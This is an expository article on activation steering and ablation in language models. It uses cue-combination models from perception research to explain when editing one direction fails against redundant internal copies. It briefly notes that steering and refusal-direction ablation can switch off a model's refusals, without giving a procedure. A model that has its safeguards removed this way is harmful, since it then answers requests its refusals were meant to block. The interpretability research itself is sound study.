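# Whether steering a single direction fails when models integrate redundant cues

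## Steering, ablation and where a model keeps copies of information

Activation steering changes what a language model does while it runs, without retraining it or rewording its prompt. The model turns text into long lists of numbers and passes them through a series of processing steps, and steering adds a chosen pattern to those numbers partway through. Researchers have used it to make models more truthful, to switch off refusals and to shift the personality a model displays. It often works, but practitioners still struggle to predict when it will fail. One suspected reason for failure is that a model holds the same information in several places, so the unedited copies can counteract an edit to one of them.

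A model asked to judge the statement "The city of Chicago is in Canada" answers FALSE. Someone then shifts the model's activations at the end of the statement towards the pattern that true statements produce. The word "Chicago" is still in the prompt, and what the model learned about Chicago in training is still in its weights. The prompt might also contain a passage that places the city in Illinois. Does the answer change to TRUE?

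Steering a single direction sometimes fails when models integrate redundant cues. Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, steered four models on prompts that instructed the model to affirm or deny a statement, and counted how often steering flipped the answer. In one dataset, the prompt could include a passage that contradicted what the model had learned in training. Steering flipped 57% of Qwen3-4B's answers without the passage and 11% with it. The other three models' answers flipped every time on this dataset, with or without the passage. Added text also made Qwen harder to steer on six of the seven other datasets, though mostly by less. Stronger steering might have flipped more of Qwen's answers, because its best setting already used the highest strength among the reported best settings.

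### Inside the model

A model first cuts its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it holds a vector of numbers, the activation (2,304 numbers in the small model Gemma-2-2B), and it updates that vector layer by layer. Each layer adds to the vector instead of replacing it. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, writes the update as

h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + block_ℓ(h_(ℓ−1))

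where h_ℓ is the activation after layer ℓ and block_ℓ is whatever that layer computes. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. Every layer reads from it and writes back to it.

A layer's two main parts are its attention heads, which bring in information from other token positions, and its MLP (a small feed-forward network), which processes each position separately. In the models discussed here, a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. After the last layer, an output step converts the final token's activation into a score for every possible next token.

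These rules determine where an edit can have an effect. *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (2025) describes a steered activation as spreading "vertically" into all later layers and "horizontally" into later tokens. It cannot affect earlier tokens of the same text, or layers below the edit that have already run.

### Finding a direction and moving along it

The usual way to find a direction is to compare averages. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, ran Llama-2 models on simple true and false statements and recorded the activation at the end of each one. They then took a difference of means:

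v = (mean activation on true statements) − (mean activation on false statements)

Much of what distinguishes one city or country from another cancels out in the averaging, and what remains points from false towards true. Dividing v by its own length gives d, a direction of length one. Steering adds a multiple of it to an activation h:

h′ = h + m·d

The number m is the dose. Its sign sets which way the activation moves and its size sets how far. Ablation instead removes whatever part of the activation lies along d:

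h′ = h − (h·d)d

Here h·d is the reading of h along d: multiply the two vectors number by number and add up the results.

Suppose activations had only two numbers, with h = (2, 1) and d = (0.6, 0.8). The reading is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2. Steering with a dose of −3 gives (2 − 1.8, 1 − 2.4) = (0.2, −1.4), whose reading is −1, so the activation has crossed from the "true" side to the "false" side. Ablation gives (2 − 1.2, 1 − 1.6) = (0.8, −0.6), whose reading is 0. Along the perpendicular direction (0.8, −0.6), the original, steered and ablated vectors all have a reading of 1, so neither operation changes any information the model stores there.

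The method can be very effective on simple statements. Marks and Tegmark took a direction from statements about cities and their negations, and applied it to statements about Spanish vocabulary. Adding it to false statements covered 0.85 of the gap between the model's scores for false and true ones, and subtracting it from true statements covered 0.97. *MURANO* (Bayat Makou, Böge and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment on Llama-2-13B and obtained 0.88 and 0.98. The edits were made at the two token positions around the final full stop, in layers 8 to 14.

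Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, treat adding a direction as a test of whether it is sufficient to produce a behaviour, and ablating it as evidence that it is necessary. *From Directions to Cones* (2025) applies both methods to factual statements, adding a truth direction to turn "No" into "Yes" and ablating it to turn "Yes" into "No". The inference from ablation is less reliable because it assumes that removing the direction removed the information.

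### Where the same information can sit

The most obvious place for a copy is another token position. Marks and Tegmark ran two prompts that differed only in the city they named, so that a statement about Canada was false for Chicago and true for Toronto. They copied activations from the Toronto run into the Chicago run, one position and layer at a time. The model's verdict shifted when they copied activations over the city's name, the end of the statement or the last token of the prompt. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) finds something similar within single words that a model has split into several tokens. The middle tokens relay information about the first token to the last along parallel paths, each token doing so within a window of two or three layers.

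Information can also sit in other directions at the same position. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, gives a minimal example where a network writes a quantity y twice, as h = (y, y). Projecting out the first coordinate leaves (0, y). A probe (a simple classifier that reads y off the activation) fails if it relied on the first coordinate, but a new probe trained on the edited activations reads y off the second without loss. Jiang's small trained networks behaved this way in every case tested. In one case, the original probe scored 0.987 before ablation and its replacement scored 0.988 after. In twelve of fifteen pairings of task and architecture, at least one training run still held readable traces after 100 of 128 directions were removed. The network may not use every readable trace, so these results do not show how many working copies there are. A network may also retain a quantity that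 a probe can no longer read. In one training run, removing 23 directions left a newly trained probe close to chance, yet the network still solved its task.

A model can also keep copies of information in other heads and layers. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, compare redundant components to an OR gate, where either A or B is enough to produce the output, so corrupting A alone changes nothing. Bayat Makou and colleagues found such a case in GPT-2 small, on sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". They replaced the output of the three heads best known for supplying "Mary" with an average. The model's preference for the right name over the wrong one rose slightly, from 3.484 to 3.520. Either other heads were already carrying the name, or they changed their contribution once the three were ablated, which researchers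 call self-repair.

When a model processes a prompt, it stores information from the prompt in each token's keys and values, which attention reads. If steering begins only with the tokens the model generates, the stored keys and values stay unchanged, and every new token still attends to them.

Finally, models store facts in their weights. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) builds on earlier work that describes an MLP as a key-value memory (distinct from the keys and values in attention). One half of the MLP matches a phrase such as "The capital city of France is", and the other half writes a representation of "Paris" into the residual stream. Steering changes an activation but not this memory, so a later layer can write the fact again if the edit has not disturbed the phrase it matches. Even a permanent edit to the weights may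 leave the model another way to produce the same behaviour. In *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) built projections into the weights of five models and then trained the models further on ordinary data. Some of the suppressed behaviour came back, although the training reversed less than 1% of the edit.

### Inherited and independent copies

To predict what an edit will do, we need to know where the model got each copy of the information. The number of copies isn't enough, because some copies change along with the original.

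Suppose the edit in the Chicago example acts on the full stop from layer 8 upwards. An attention head at the last token reads the full stop in layer 15, and the copy it writes inherits the edit. The activation over "Chicago" does not, because it comes earlier in the text and cannot read from the full stop. The last token may also still carry information it read from the full stop in layer 5, below the edit, or a head in layer 20 may read "Chicago" directly. The activation over "Chicago" and any copies made in these two ways are independent of the edit and still support FALSE.

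A layer above the edit can produce an independent copy of the information even at the edited position. If that layer reads only directions perpendicular to d, adding m·d affects what it reads only through the rescaling that models commonly apply to the whole vector before each layer. When m·d is large, this rescaling noticeably shrinks the components perpendicular to d.

Experimenters can tell the two kinds of copy apart by running the model with and without the edit and comparing activations elsewhere. An activation that does not change is independent, and many will be mixtures of the two. It is harder to find out which route a change took. Heimersheim and Nanda note that altering one component normally affects everything downstream of it. They recommend path patching, which lets a change reach a single chosen component and holds the other routes fixed.

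Steering can work even when the model has an independent copy of the information. In the Spanish vocabulary experiment, the Spanish word remained unedited earlier in the prompt, so a later layer could have worked out the correct verdict again, yet the edit still covered most of the gap. For steering to fail, a later component has to read the copy and give it enough weight against the edited one. Cue-combination models in perception research describe how observers weight redundant sources, so they are a natural candidate for predicting when steering fails. Editing a direction at every token position and layer, as *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) does when it ablates the refusal direction, removes the copies at other positions but not those along other directions.

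### Three results that go by the name of failure

Steering sometimes does not change the output. Billa steered two small models towards "Paris" on prompts whose answer was London. Steering at a late layer changed the completions, but steering at the middle layer, where many practitioners steer by default, had no effect on either model.

In other cases the output moves, but not far enough to change the answer. This shift can be measured in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of two answers. A model that gives FALSE 90% and TRUE 10% has log-odds of about 2.2 in favour of FALSE. Reducing that by 1 leaves FALSE at 1.2, or 77%, so FALSE is still the more likely answer. Real shifts can be much smaller. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), truth directions fitted to a single domain widened the gap between correct and incorrect answers by about 0.10 on the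 questions where the model was already most confident. This reinforced answers the model already favoured rather than correcting wrong ones. A shift of 0.10 would take an answer from 50% to 52.5%.

Steering can also make the text incoherent. In *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026), a dose of +5 suppressed the past tense, as intended, but also derailed the response. Wang and colleagues count a success only when the behaviour changes and the text stays coherent, and they report incoherence separately.

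Many experiments do not distinguish between these results. Adarsh and colleagues used string matching to check whether the label had switched, so the 89% of Qwen's answers that did not flip could include any of the three. Redundant copies would most naturally produce a small shift or none, while incoherence suggests that the steering was too strong. Steering can also clearly change the output in the wrong direction. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) cites earlier work on "anti-steerable" concepts, for which the steering vector produces the opposite of the intended effect.

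### Four explanations

The first view is that steering shifts the odds a model starts from while the prompt supplies evidence, so enough text can outweigh a given amount of steering. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) puts this view in mathematical form.

The second is that later layers read copies the edit missed and so restore the behaviour. Garg and Beck (2026) saw a similar effect in *Spontaneous Context Restoration* when they corrupted words in a prompt instead of steering. Influence moved from corrupted to clean token positions in deeper layers.

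The third explanation is that the chosen direction is the problem. The model may not use that direction, or the direction may work differently in another context. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026), the same steering had the expected effect in an empty prompt and the opposite effect after one long conversation.

The fourth is that later layers respond to the disturbance itself, whatever the prompt supports, and cancel part of it.

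## What cue-combination models predict when one cue is altered

Perception researchers measure how much a person relies on a source of evidence by altering it slightly and seeing how far the person's judgement shifts. Steering a language model is similar, because it alters one copy of some information and leaves the independent copies unchanged. If the equations that predict the shift in people also hold for language models, we should be able to use them to work out how strong an edit has to be, and when no edit to a single copy will be enough.

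A cue is one source of evidence about a quantity or an answer. For example, the look of a mug and its feel between finger and thumb are both cues to its width. They are redundant because they carry the same information, but neither is exact. A cue's reliability is the inverse of its variance, r = 1/σ², so a cue whose readings scatter less is more reliable.

### Averaging cues by their reliability

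Suppose several cues each give a reading x_i of the same quantity s, and each reading has its own independent Gaussian (bell-shaped) error with variance σ_i². The value of s that best fits the readings is the one that makes this sum smallest:

Σ r_i (x_i − s)²

A miss of a given size counts for more if the cue is reliable. Setting the derivative to zero gives Σ r_i (x_i − s) = 0, and solving for s gives a weighted average:

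ŝ = Σ w_i x_i, where w_i = r_i / Σ r_j

*Ideal-Observer Models of Cue Integration* (Landy, Banks and Knill, 2011) describes reliability weighting as producing the unbiased estimate with the lowest variance. The reliability of this estimate is the sum of the cues' reliabilities, so it is never noisier than an estimate from the best single cue.

If four cues each have a variance of 1 and all read 10, each gets a weight of one quarter. Shifting one cue by 8 moves the estimate by 2, to 12, while shifting all four moves it by 8, to 18. If one cue is deleted instead, the estimate stays at 10 because the other three still average 10. Its variance rises by a third, from 1/4 to 1/3, so an experimenter who looked only at the average estimate would conclude that the deleted cue had done nothing.

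Setting a cue to zero is different from deleting it. If one of the four cues reads 0 instead of 10 and the observer still gives it a quarter of the weight, the estimate falls to 7.5. Ablating a direction sets the reading along it to 0, which is closer to a false reading than to a missing one, unless later layers can detect that the information is missing.

### Sight, touch and sound

The best-known test of these equations is *Humans integrate visual and haptic information in a statistically optimal fashion*, in which Ernst and Banks (2002) asked four people to judge the height of a ridge about 55 mm tall. They saw the ridge as a three-dimensional pattern of dots and felt it through two force-feedback devices, one on the index finger and one on the thumb. Each trial presented two ridges for one second each, and the observer picked the taller one.

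Ernst and Banks first measured each sense alone. They defined the threshold as the height difference at which observers picked the taller ridge 84% of the time. For touch it was about 8.5% of the ridge's height. For vision it was 4% when the dots were clean and 20% when the experimenters scattered them heavily in depth. Thresholds are proportional to the standard deviation of the underlying estimate, so the predicted weight for vision is

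w_V = T_H² / (T_V² + T_H²)

where T_V and T_H are the thresholds for vision and touch. With the rounded figures above, vision should get a weight of 0.82 with clean dots and 0.15 with the noisiest ones.

The experimenters then made the seen and felt heights of one ridge differ by up to 6 mm, a conflict that none of the observers noticed. They looked for the ordinary ridge, with equal seen and felt heights, that seemed as tall. If the seen height is 58 mm, the felt height is 52 mm and the match is at 57 mm, vision has a weight of 5/6. As visual noise increased, the weight of vision fell much as predicted from the single-sense trials alone. The noise level changed at random from trial to trial, so the observers must have set their weights within the one-second presentation.

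Thresholds with both senses also matched the prediction. This check matters because a person who used sight on some trials and touch on others could produce the same average weights, but would not become more precise. Combining two cues lowers the threshold by at most a factor of √2, and by much less when one cue dominates. With clean dots, the combined threshold should be about 3.6%, compared with 4% for vision alone.

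*The Ventriloquist Effect Results from Near-Optimal Bimodal Integration* (Alais and Burr, 2004) tested cue combination with a flash of light and a click. Observers could locate the click to within about 6°, a small blob of light to about 1°, and a very blurred blob to about 20°. With the small blob, the combined event appeared closer to the light, as in ventriloquism. With the very blurred blob, the click mostly determined where the event appeared. Across six observers, in conditions where sight and hearing were about equally good, using both cues improved thresholds by a factor of 1.425 over the average for either sense alone, compared with a predicted 1.414.

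The result has also been found in newer settings. In *Humans optimally integrate cutaneous and proprioceptive cues in haptic size perception*, Allen and Goldreich (2026) had people judge the size of a disc held between thumb and finger, using the spread of the fingers and the dent the disc made in the skin. They tested optimal combination against relying on the better cue alone and against a plain average. In *Learning new perceptual skills* (2026), adding noise to a depth cue immediately lowered its weight, even when the other cue was a sound that participants had only recently learned to use to judge depth.

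*Texture and haptic cues in slant discrimination* (2005) reports that people weighted cues by reliability but did not combine them optimally. Alais and Burr mention an experiment on sight and hearing in which vision had more influence than its reliability warranted. So a language model could weight cues roughly by reliability without matching the exact values that optimal combination predicts.

### Cues that follow the change and cues that do not

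An experimenter who alters one cue may overlook others. Landy, Banks and Knill illustrate this with work by Buckley and Frisby, whose observers judged the depth of raised ridges. Some ridges were real, made of textured card on a wooden form, and others were images on a computer display. The experimenters varied the depth indicated by binocular disparity (the difference between the two eyes' views) separately from the depth indicated by texture. Perceived depth rose by about 0.95 for each unit of disparity depth on the real ridges, and by clearly less on the display.

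The likely reason is a third cue, focus, which comes from blur and from the effort of the eye's lens. A real ridge that protrudes further also changes the focus cues, whereas a screen is always flat. The slope on real ridges therefore measured the weights of disparity and focus together:

- on real ridges, slope = w_disparity + w_focus
- on the display, slope = w_disparity

When Frisby, Buckley and Horsman had observers look through pinholes, which make everything look about equally sharp, the results for real ridges became similar to those for the display.

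When the shape of a real ridge changes, the focus cue changes with it. On a screen, the focus cue does not change, and it pulls the judgement back towards flat. Inherited and independent copies in a language model differ in the same way. The measured effect of steering a direction combines the weight of that direction with the weight of everything downstream that inherits the edit, so it does not isolate the direction's own weight.

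A cue's measured threshold also depends on whether the other cues are absent or merely held constant. If two independent cues each have a standard deviation of 1, each has a threshold of 1 when measured alone. If the second cue is present but fixed, a change in the first moves the estimate only half as far, while the noise of the estimate falls only to 0.71, so the threshold rises to 0.71/0.5, or about 1.41. Researchers can seldom remove every other copy of a fact from a language model, so they risk similarly underestimating the copy they are measuring.

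Noise added after the cues are combined causes another error in the predicted weights. Suppose two cues have variances of 1 and 4, which gives the better one a weight of 0.8. If the observer's final decision adds a variance of 4 to every measurement, the single-cue tests would give variances of 5 and 8, and a predicted weight of only 0.62. Random sampling of a language model's output adds this kind of noise, which researchers can avoid by reading the probabilities directly.

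### Choosing between two answers

Many steering experiments ask for TRUE or FALSE instead of a quantity. Suppose the observer knows that the true value is either +s or −s, with both equally likely. A reading x_i favours +s to the extent that it lies closer to +s than to −s. Under the Gaussian formula, its contribution to the log-odds is

[(x_i + s)² − (x_i − s)²] / 2σ_i² = 2·s·x_i / σ_i²

The observer adds these contributions. Unlike the weights in an average, they do not have to sum to one, so altering one cue changes the log-odds by an amount that does not depend on the others. More supporting cues increase the change needed to flip the answer, but they do not reduce the edit's effect on the log-odds.

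For example, let s and every variance be 1, and let four cues each read 0.75, so that each adds 1.5 to the log-odds.

| Change to one of the four cues | Log-odds for +s | Probability of +s |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 0.998 |
| Deleted | 4.5 | 0.989 |
| Reversed | 3 | 0.953 |

Reversing one cue halves the total log-odds, but the observer still picks +s with about 95% confidence. Probabilities near 1 change little even when much of the evidence is lost, so an experimenter needs the log-odds to see the loss. To bring the total log-odds to zero, the altered cue would have to contribute −4.5, which means moving its reading from 0.75 to −2.25. If it were the only cue, its reading would need to move only a quarter as far, to 0. In this symmetric case, setting a cue's reading to zero is equivalent to deleting the cue, because zero lies halfway between the two answers.

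The sum describes a language model better than the average does. The difference between the model's scores for two possible next tokens is exactly the log-odds between them, and each layer adds its contribution to the residual stream. The match is imperfect because layers also rescale and transform their inputs.

The flip rate can drop even when the effect of steering on the log-odds stays the same. Suppose steering shifts the log-odds by 5 on every prompt, so that it flips any answer with a margin below 5. If the experimenter adds a passage that increases every margin by 3, steering will flip only the answers whose original margin was below 2. The drop that Adarsh and colleagues found in Qwen3-4B could have happened this way, but flip counts alone cannot show whether it did.

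### Copies that share their errors

So far we have assumed that each cue's error is independent. Copies of a cue inside a model may have correlated errors, since two of them can derive from the same misreading of the prompt. *Correctly establishing evidence for cue combination via gains in sensory precision* (2023) notes that perception researchers also usually assume uncorrelated noise, although this assumption may not always hold.

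If n cues have a variance of 1 and every pair has a correlation of ρ, their average has a variance of

[1 + (n − 1)ρ] / n

The variance of the combined estimate, relative to that of one cue, is 0.25 for four independent cues and 0.85 for four cues with a correlation of 0.8. Deleting one of the correlated cues raises the variance by only 2%, to 0.87, whereas deleting one of the independent cues raises it by a third. An observer who treated the correlated cues as independent would be far too confident. For example, if four identical cues each carry log-odds of 1.5, the correct total is 1.5, but this observer would add them up to get 6.

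People can take correlations between cues into account. In *Normative evidence weighing and accumulation in correlated environments*, participants made visual decisions from pairs of correlated observations. The ideal observer gives positively correlated observations less weight, because they are partly redundant, and negatively correlated ones more. Participants came close to this weighting with little training, even though the correlation changed between trials without warning.

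When the cues also differ in reliability, the weights can become negative. Landy, Banks and Knill credit Oruç, Maloney and Landy, writing in 2003, with the extension of the weighted average to correlated cues. For two cues with standard deviations σ_1 and σ_2, the best weight for cue 1 is

w_1 = (σ_2² − ρσ_1σ_2) / (σ_1² + σ_2² − 2ρσ_1σ_2)

and cue 2 gets the remainder. Radchenko, Vasnev and Wang (2023), in *Too similar to combine?*, study the same formula for economic forecasts. If cue 1 is the noisier of the two, its weight is negative whenever the correlation exceeds σ_2/σ_1.

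Suppose the noisier cue has a standard deviation of 2, the cleaner cue has a standard deviation of 1, and their errors have a correlation of 0.8. The weights are then −1/3 and 4/3. If the noisier cue reads 13 and the cleaner cue reads 11, the best estimate is about 10.3, which is outside the range of the two readings. The errors tend to be in the same direction, and the noisier cue's error tends to be larger, so the difference between the readings indicates the direction of both errors. The combined estimate has a variance of 0.8, compared with 1 for the cleaner cue alone, so the noisier cue is useful even though its weight is negative.

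Raising the noisier reading by 3 would lower this estimate by 1. Steering could therefore push an answer the wrong way even if the chosen direction represents the concept correctly. This might explain some "anti-steerable" concepts. A model component with a negative weight would oppose another component's signal.

Radchenko and colleagues also describe a case where the noisier source is the cleaner one plus extra noise, so its best weight is exactly zero. Similarly, a later layer in a language model gains nothing by reading a degraded copy if it can still read the original. Such a copy could be easy for a probe to detect yet have no influence on the answer, so steering or ablating it would do nothing.

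Negative weights are also unstable. With standard deviations of 1.1 and 1, the noisier cue gets a weight of 0.19 when the correlation is 0.85, but −0.38 when it is 0.95. In forecasting, weights estimated at correlations this high are so uncertain that setting negative ones to zero often improves the forecast. A network trained on limited data may therefore fail to find the optimal weights, and the sign of a copy's influence may vary between otherwise similar models.

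### When the conflict is too large to average

Reliability weighting assumes that all the cues come from the same source. If a voice comes from the left and moving lips are seen far to the right, averaging their positions would place the speaker between them, where there is no one. An observer should first judge whether the two cues share a source, a step perception researchers call causal inference.

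Körding, Beierholm and colleagues (2007), in *Causal Inference in Multisensory Perception*, presented brief flashes and noises at five positions between 10° left and 10° right. Nineteen participants reported where they saw the flash and where they heard the sound. In the model, the observer estimates the probability that both came from one place, then uses that probability to weight two estimates, one that combines the cues and one that keeps them apart. With four fitted parameters, the model explained 97% of the variance in 250 response frequencies. It also reproduced the finding that the flash shifted the reported sound location toward itself less when the two were farther apart. A model that always combined the cues explained only 56% of the variance and predicted much larger shifts than the participants showed.

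A simplified version shows how the pull depends on the conflict. Let each of two cues have a variance of 1, let sources lie anywhere in a range of 20, and let one source and two sources be equally likely beforehand. If there is one source, the readings differ only through noise, so a difference of d has a probability density of exp(−d²/4)/√(4π). If there are two, the second reading could be almost anywhere in the range, with a density of about 1/20. The odds in favour of one source are therefore

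20 × exp(−d²/4) / √(4π) ≈ 5.64 × exp(−d²/4)

If the observer were sure that the cues had a single source, each cue would pull the estimate of the other's position by d/2. The actual pull is d/2 times the probability of a single source.

| Conflict d | Probability of one source | Actual pull | Pull if the observer always averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.81 | 0.41 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.0 |
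| 3 | 0.37 | 0.56 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 0.09 | 0.19 | 2.0 |

As the conflict between the cues grows, the altered cue's pull rises and then falls. The change is gradual, as it is in people. *Coupling Causal Inference and Cross-Modal Recalibration* (2026), a review, describes partial integration at intermediate distances. Observers can also use clues other than the size of the conflict. Landy, Banks and Knill cite an experiment in which people stopped combining sight and touch when the felt object was in a different place from the seen one.

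Körding and colleagues also analysed an experiment in which people reported whether a light and a sound had one cause. When people reported two causes, they placed the sound slightly too far from the light. Their model reproduces this error without assuming that the light repels the sound. Noise sometimes makes the sound seem further from the light than it is, and people tend to report two causes on those trials. Selecting trials by their outcome could mislead steering researchers in the same way. If they analyse only the runs in which a model kept its original answer, those runs will tend to be ones that strongly favoured that answer anyway, and the model may appear to have overcorrected.

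Observers may also discount a cue when they know that all the cues concern the same object. Landy, Maloney and colleagues (1995) proposed in *Measurement and Modeling of Depth Cue Combination* that a cue should get less weight the further its reading is from the others, and they called this robustness. With only two cues, though, it is unclear which one is the outlier.

Knill's 2007 model, which Landy, Banks and Knill describe, considers how each cue can fail. An ellipse in the eye's image usually comes from a slanted circle, so its shape is a good cue to slant. Occasionally it comes from an object that really is elliptical, which makes the cue almost useless. Their illustration assumes that 90% of ellipses in the world are circles. When disparity indicates a similar slant, the observer averages the two cues. When disparity indicates a very different slant, the object is most likely not a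 circle, and disparity determines the perceived slant. Girshick and Banks found conditions in which texture determined the perceived slant instead, which they could explain by assuming that either cue could be badly wrong.

The two-answer example changes considerably under this assumption. Suppose the observer allows a 10% chance that any given cue has failed and could read anything within a range of 20. The probability density of a reading x, if the correct answer is +1, becomes

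0.9 × (Gaussian density at x, centred on +1) + 0.1 × 1/20

and similarly for −1. The three unaltered cues now contribute about 4.4 to the log-odds in total. As the experimenter pushes the fourth cue towards −1 and beyond, its contribution reaches a low of −3.2 at a reading of about −2.1. It then shrinks to −0.6 at a reading of −4 and to almost nothing at −5. The total never falls below 1.1, so no dose applied to that one cue flips the answer. Moving two of the four cues to −2.1 does flip it, with a total of about −3.6.

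Different parts of the brain appear to hold different versions of the estimate. *Cortical Hierarchies Perform Bayesian Causal Inference in Multisensory Perception* (Rohe and Noppeney, 2015) reports a brain-imaging experiment in which people located lights and sounds. Early visual and auditory areas kept the two signals separate, a later area combined them as though they always had one source, and only an area further along took account of whether they did. If language models were organised similarly, the effect of an edit would depend on whether it came before or after the model compared its copies of the information.

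### Altering neurons instead of stimuli

In the human experiments, researchers altered the stimulus itself, so every copy of that information the brain later made included the change. Steering intervenes partway through processing, when unaltered copies may already exist. The closest equivalents to steering are experiments that alter neurons directly.

*Cortical microstimulation influences perceptual judgements of motion direction* (Salzman, Britten and Newsome, 1990) describes an experiment in which monkeys watched a cloud of dots, some moving together and the rest at random, and indicated the overall direction with an eye movement. The experimenters passed a weak current through a cluster of neurons in area MT, a region of the visual cortex that responds to motion. All the neurons in the cluster responded most strongly to roughly the same direction. The monkeys then chose that direction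 more often, much as if more of the dots had been moving that way. The log-odds sum predicts this shift when an experimenter adds a fixed amount of evidence.

In *Focal optogenetic suppression in macaque area MT biases direction discrimination and decision confidence, but only transiently* (2018), Fetsch and colleagues used light to silence similar clusters of neurons. The monkeys' choices shifted away from the silenced neurons' preferred direction, and their confidence changed to match. The effect weakened over tens of minutes within a session, which suggests that areas receiving input from MT had adjusted. It also largely disappeared when the dots and the silencing lasted longer than 350 milliseconds.

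Cue-combination models with fixed weights do not explain either kind of fading. A language model with frozen parameters cannot show the slow adjustment across trials, because it processes each prompt afresh. It could still show the fast adjustment, because later layers and later tokens can respond to an edit within a single run.

In a third experiment, reported in *Robust neuronal dynamics in premotor cortex during motor planning* (2016), Li, Daie, Svoboda and Druckmann trained mice to plan a movement and remember the plan during a short delay. Silencing the premotor cortex on one side of the brain disrupted the neural activity that encoded the plan, but the activity soon recovered. It did not recover when the experimenters silenced both sides, so the intact hemisphere had evidently supplied the missing information. When they cut the connection between the hemispheres, each side could still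 maintain a plan by itself.

The recovery in these mice was more complete than cue combination predicts. An observer who averages an altered cue with an intact one reaches an estimate between the two and stays there. In the mice, the intact copy of the activity restored the disrupted copy to its original course.

### Predictions for steering

Cue-combination models make the following predictions about language models. Predictions 1 to 6 assume fixed weights. Predictions 7 and 8 assume that the model also responds to conflict between its copies.

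1. When a model chooses between two answers, a given dose shifts the log-odds by the same amount however much other evidence the prompt contains. The dose needed to flip the answer grows in proportion to the margin it has to overcome. If the shift itself shrinks as evidence accumulates, simple addition is wrong.

2. When the answer is a quantity, the same edit moves it less as the independent copies become more numerous or more reliable. Editing one of four equal copies moves the answer a quarter as far as editing all four.

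3. Researchers can predict a copy's influence before they steer it, from how accurately that copy tracks the answer when the others are absent. Adding noise to the copy should reduce its influence by a calculable amount. Without such a measurement, they could choose weights afterwards to fit almost any result.

4. Removing one of several agreeing, independent copies leaves the answer unchanged but lowers its log-odds. The losses from removing copies one at a time add up to the loss from removing them together. A larger joint loss would mean that the remaining copies had compensated.

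5. An edit has the combined weight of the copy it alters and of every copy that inherits the change. Editing information before the model has copied it should therefore have more effect than editing a single copy afterwards.

6. Removing one of several copies that share their errors costs very little. Steering a noisy copy can move the answer the wrong way if its errors closely follow those of a cleaner copy.

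7. If the model judges whether its copies have one source, the influence of an edit rises with the dose and then falls, while the text stays coherent. The peak depends on the gap between the edited and unedited copies. Moving the unedited copies in the same direction should restore the influence, which would not happen if the large dose had simply damaged the model's processing.

8. If the model discounts outliers, there may be no dose that flips the answer through one copy, while moderate doses to several copies succeed. Simple addition predicts no such difference: half the dose on each of two equally reliable, independent copies should have the same effect as the full dose on one.

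9. Without a further mechanism, the shift persists for as long as steering continues. New evidence in the text can outweigh it but does not reduce it. If the edited activation itself returns to its original state, as the activity in the mice did, some other process must be repairing it.

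## First view: steering adds evidence that the context can outweigh

Bigelow and colleagues start from Bayesian statistics rather than perception research. In their account, a language model compares two descriptions of the text in its prompt. Examples in the prompt serve as evidence, and steering changes the starting odds. They also predict that a given dose of steering shifts the log-odds by the same amount whatever else the prompt contains.

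The main experiments concern personas. A prompt contains a series of questions, each with the answer a psychopath would give, followed by a new question. After a few examples the model still answers as usual, but after enough of them it answers as a psychopath would. Here c is the persona, c′ is any other behaviour, and x is the set of examples.

### One equation for prompts and steering

Bayes' rule gives the odds of the persona once the model has read the examples:

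p(c|x) / p(c′|x) = [p(c) / p(c′)] × [p(x|c) / p(x|c′)]

The first ratio on the right is the prior odds. The second measures how much better the persona explains the examples than the alternative does. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so we can work out each term separately.

The log prior odds are a constant, b, which is negative for a persona that training has suppressed.

The evidence term depends on N, the number of examples. Bigelow and colleagues assume that a description loses a fixed amount of log-likelihood for every answer it gets wrong. All the examples match the persona, so the persona loses nothing and the alternative loses N times that amount. The evidence would then grow in proportion to N. Real models learn more slowly than this. In earlier work on long prompts, a model's error on the n-th example fell as a power of n, and Bigelow and colleagues use the same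 curve to discount the evidence. If the n-th example contributes A/n^α, with α between 0 and 1, then N examples contribute approximately

∫₀^N A·n^(−α) dn = [A / (1−α)]·N^(1−α) = γ·N^(1−α)

Here γ = A/(1−α) sets the strength of the evidence, and α sets how quickly the returns diminish. With α = 0, every example would count equally.

The steering term rests on an assumption of linearity: at the steered layer, the log-odds between c and c′ equal w·h plus a constant, where h is the activation and w is a fixed list of weights. Steering replaces h with h + m·d, so

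w·(h + m·d) = w·h + m·(w·d)

The dose m therefore adds a·m to the log-odds, where a = w·d. Neither w nor d depends on the prompt, so the shift is the same for every prompt. Bigelow and colleagues also assume that different concepts lie along nearly perpendicular directions, so that moving along d does not affect the others. Their d is the unscaled difference of means, so a dose of 1 moves the activation by the full difference between the average activations of the two sets of training texts.

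The three terms together give

log-odds = a·m + b + γ·N^(1−α)

and the probability of the persona's answer is 1/(1 + e^(−log-odds)). (One of the paper's equations has the opposite sign in the exponent, which would make the persona less likely as the evidence for it grew.)

Bigelow and colleagues describe a·m as a change to the prior because it does not depend on the examples. The equation would look the same if steering were one more piece of evidence. It would then be the log-odds sum for cue combination, with a·m as the altered cue.

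### Where the balance tips

The model is undecided when the log-odds are zero. Setting the sum to zero and solving for N gives the crossover point, the number of examples at which the persona takes over:

N* = [−(a·m + b) / γ]^(1/(1−α))

The formula applies only while a·m + b is negative. Otherwise the persona is already ahead with no examples at all.

For example, with the invented values a = 2, b = −6, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, the crossover is (6 − 2m)².

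| Dose m | Starting log-odds, a·m + b | Examples needed, N* |
|---|---|---|
| +2 | −2 | 4 |
| +1 | −4 | 16 |
| 0 | −6 | 36 |
| −1 | −8 | 64 |
| −3 | −12 | 144 |

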